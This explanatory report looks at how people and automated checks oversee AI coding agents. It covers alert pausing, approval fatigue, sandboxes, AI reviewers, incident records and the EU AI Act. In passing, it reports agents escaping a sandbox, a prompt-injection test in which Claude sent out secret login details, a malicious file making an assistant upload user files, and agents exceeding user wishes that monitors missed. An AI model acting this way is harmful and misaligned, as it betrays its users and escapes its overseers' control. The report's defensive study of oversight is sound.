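When work continues by default, an alert that nobody acts on changes nothing. Once OpenAI has built the automatic stop, work will stop if nobody acts on a serious alert, and someone will have to decide to keep it going.

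OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company now knows what behaviour to look for. The page would also have come later than the June alert, which gave staff two weeks' warning. The rule about pausing might have made more difference. If the June alert had been classed among the most serious, responders could not have shown that it was false, because it was correct.

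Pausing by default is expensive when most alarms are false. Suppose a company pages its staff 100 times a month and two of the pages concern real problems. Within 30 minutes, staff can clear 70 of the 98 false alarms and confirm one of the two real problems. If runs continue by default, staff stop only the one with the confirmed problem. If unresolved runs pause by default, 30 runs stop in total, of which 28 are harmless. If each needless pause costs $5,000 in idle computers and lost time, pausing by default is worthwhile only if catching the second problem saves more than $140,000. Preventing a break-in at another company could easily save that much, but preventing a bad edit to a test file would not, which is a good reason to reserve pausing by default for serious alerts.

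The rule also makes a shortage of reviewers more obvious. In the simple queue described earlier, one reviewer handles six flags an hour. If that reviewer is busy half the time, about 22 per cent of flags take more than 30 minutes to settle. If the reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time, 74 per cent do. Hardly anyone may notice these delays if work continues by default, but researchers complain when their experiments are paused.

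Those complaints could lead a company to hire more reviewers or improve its monitor. They could also pressure responders to call a flag false without checking it properly, which would defeat the rule. A company could guard against this by having someone recheck a sample of cleared flags.

Among OpenAI's internal coding agents, no real conversation reached the highest severity level in five months. If severe alerts are that rare elsewhere, pauses should be uncommon. Hacking tests may produce many more severe alerts, because much of what agents do in them looks like an attack.

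### Approving commands by habit

Approval prompts already stop the work until someone approves it. But a person who is present and wants to get on with the job can end the interruption most quickly by approving the request.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026); an earlier figure was 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that people approve carelessly, because most commands are probably safe. If 97 per cent of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent.

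Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An AI check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check had allowed.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the study has limits. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study, so they might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own AI check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

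Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the earlier evidence on repeated warnings, although testers who saw many prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts would not solve the problem by itself.

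People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3 per cent of commands. A plan covers a whole piece of work and comes when the user is thinking about what they want. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the difference does not measure how well people spot danger.

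Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

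Anthropic suggests that experienced users still monitor the agent and step in when needed. That may be partly true, but an agent that doesn't stop for approval also gives its user more occasions to interrupt it. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of cases), and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

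People were also less involved in complex tasks on Anthropic's public API. They had some involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, such as finding unknown security holes.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers set limits before a task, worked out a plan with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and noticed trouble mainly through signs such as an unusually long run.

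The people reviewing agents' results took shortcuts. Some treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd. One person gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

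Developers also tended to trust the agent when they lacked the knowledge to check it. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". More time would not have helped much, because the developer lacked the knowledge to judge the code well.

Other developers were stricter. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code behaved. When an agent fixed a fault, developers felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

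Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these habits as efficient but imperfect oversight, and as necessary adaptations to systems too fast and complex to follow in full. The study is too small to show how common each habit is. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to leave them unwatched. Doing so would be riskier with agents that work for hours.

### Sandboxes, AI review and human approval

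One alternative to approving every command is to limit what the agent can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent. In the sandbox, the agent could change files in its own workspace without asking but had no network access by default.

A sandbox can also stop harm that a person has unknowingly requested. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by tricking an employee into giving Claude a prompt with a buried instruction to send out secret login details. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking the network connection or keeping the login details out of Claude's reach would have prevented this. An AI check on whether Claude was following the user's wishes would not have helped, because the instruction came from the user.

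But sandboxes fail too. OpenAI's agents escaped from one, and an outside researcher found that a malicious file could make Anthropic's Cowork assistant upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's sandbox allowed the upload because the product needed to connect to Anthropic's own service.

An AI reviewer takes over the decisions that a sandbox leaves open. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick first check that errs towards blocking, followed by slower reasoning about anything it flags. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

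On 10,000 real actions, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, while the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. The full system missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

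False alarms do little harm here because an agent that receives a refusal usually finds another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with AI review. But users chose their method, and may have chosen differently for risky work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

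| Method | What people have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Judge each command | People approve dangerous commands by habit |
| Sandbox | Set the limits and decide on exceptions | Harm can occur inside the limits or through a permitted connection |
| AI review | Step in after repeated refusals | The model may wrongly infer that the user agreed |
| Human approval for irreversible actions | Judge a few important commands | Someone has to identify these actions correctly, and people may still approve by habit |

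These methods can work together. A sandbox can contain routine work, an AI model can review requests to go beyond it, and people can decide whether to allow irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public interface are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would need eight approvals. However, the estimate comes from Claude's judgement of single actions, and several reversible actions can add up to serious harm.

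Eight prompts are few enough to read carefully, but the testers' poor results early in their sessions suggest that many people won't. A prompt for an irreversible action should therefore look different from ordinary ones and state what the user could lose. For example, "Delete 2,140 customer orders, with no backup" is easier to judge than the command that would delete them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

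### Owners, deadlines and reasons

When a flag goes to several teams, each may assume that another is dealing with it, so every flag needs one owner with the authority to stop the work. The decision to restart can matter as much as the decision to stop, as it did in July. OpenAI plans to specify which teams must join the response when agents misbehave, and who may pause the activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart.

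A record for an alert about agents scanning an internal network might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The security engineer on call, who may stop the test without asking anyone |
| Deadline | 14:30, half an hour after the page |
| If nobody decides by then | The test pauses |
| Decision | Let the test continue |
| Reason | The scan came from a known hacking test, and the network logs show no connections outside it |
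| Reopen if | Any agent in the test triggers another alert |

The reason has to explain why the activity is safe. "Known hacking test" would only identify the activity's source. The more specific reason in the table also gives the next person something to check. If the logs turn out to be incomplete, they will know the decision may have been wrong.

The last line connects separate alerts. If OpenAI had kept such a record in June and linked it to the July alert, the leaders handling the July incident might have learned about the message board from their own colleagues' notes. Records also let a company look for patterns, such as a single reason behind half of all dismissals.

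Writing reasons takes time away from reviewing alerts, though. If a responder spends two minutes on each alert, another minute of writing would cut the number they can handle by a third. A company could require a written explanation for serious alerts and offer a short list of standard reasons for the rest, but people might then pick the first reason on the list without thinking.

### What Article 14 requires

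Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and detect faults, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias and let them override the system's output or stop the system.

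The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Most code-review agents and AI monitors probably don't count as high-risk, but the law shows what legislators expect of a human overseer.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, replacing 2 August 2026. High-risk AI in certain regulated products has until August 2028.

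Critics object that an organisation could name a trained overseer with full authority but give that person no time to oversee anything. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the problem as a condition:

number of cases × time needed for each ≤ reviewers' available time

Suppose a bank's overseer receives 400 automated credit decisions a day, and a proper review takes six minutes. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, the overseer can review 80 properly or glance at all 400 for just over a minute each. If a bad decision gets through, the bank can still name the overseer as the person responsible. Naito cites the scholar Madeleine Elish's term for someone in this position, a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame without having had real control.

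There is some evidence that less time leads to worse review. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Naito also calculates that if the workload grew by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers would postpone overload by only 2.6 years. This result is theoretical and based on an assumed growth rate. It concerns fields such as patents and court cases, where anyone can submit more work. A company that runs its own agents can run fewer of them, or slow them down, if its reviewers fall behind.

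Article 26 does not mention time, although a regulator could reasonably count time as part of the "necessary support". Inspectors will also have trouble deciding whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective, or when overseers are sufficiently aware of automation bias.

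An organisation could report how many cases each overseer receives, how long they spend on each and how many planted errors they catch. These figures would be better evidence than a job title and a training certificate. At the bank, the number of cases and the time available would be enough to show that four in five decisions get no proper review.
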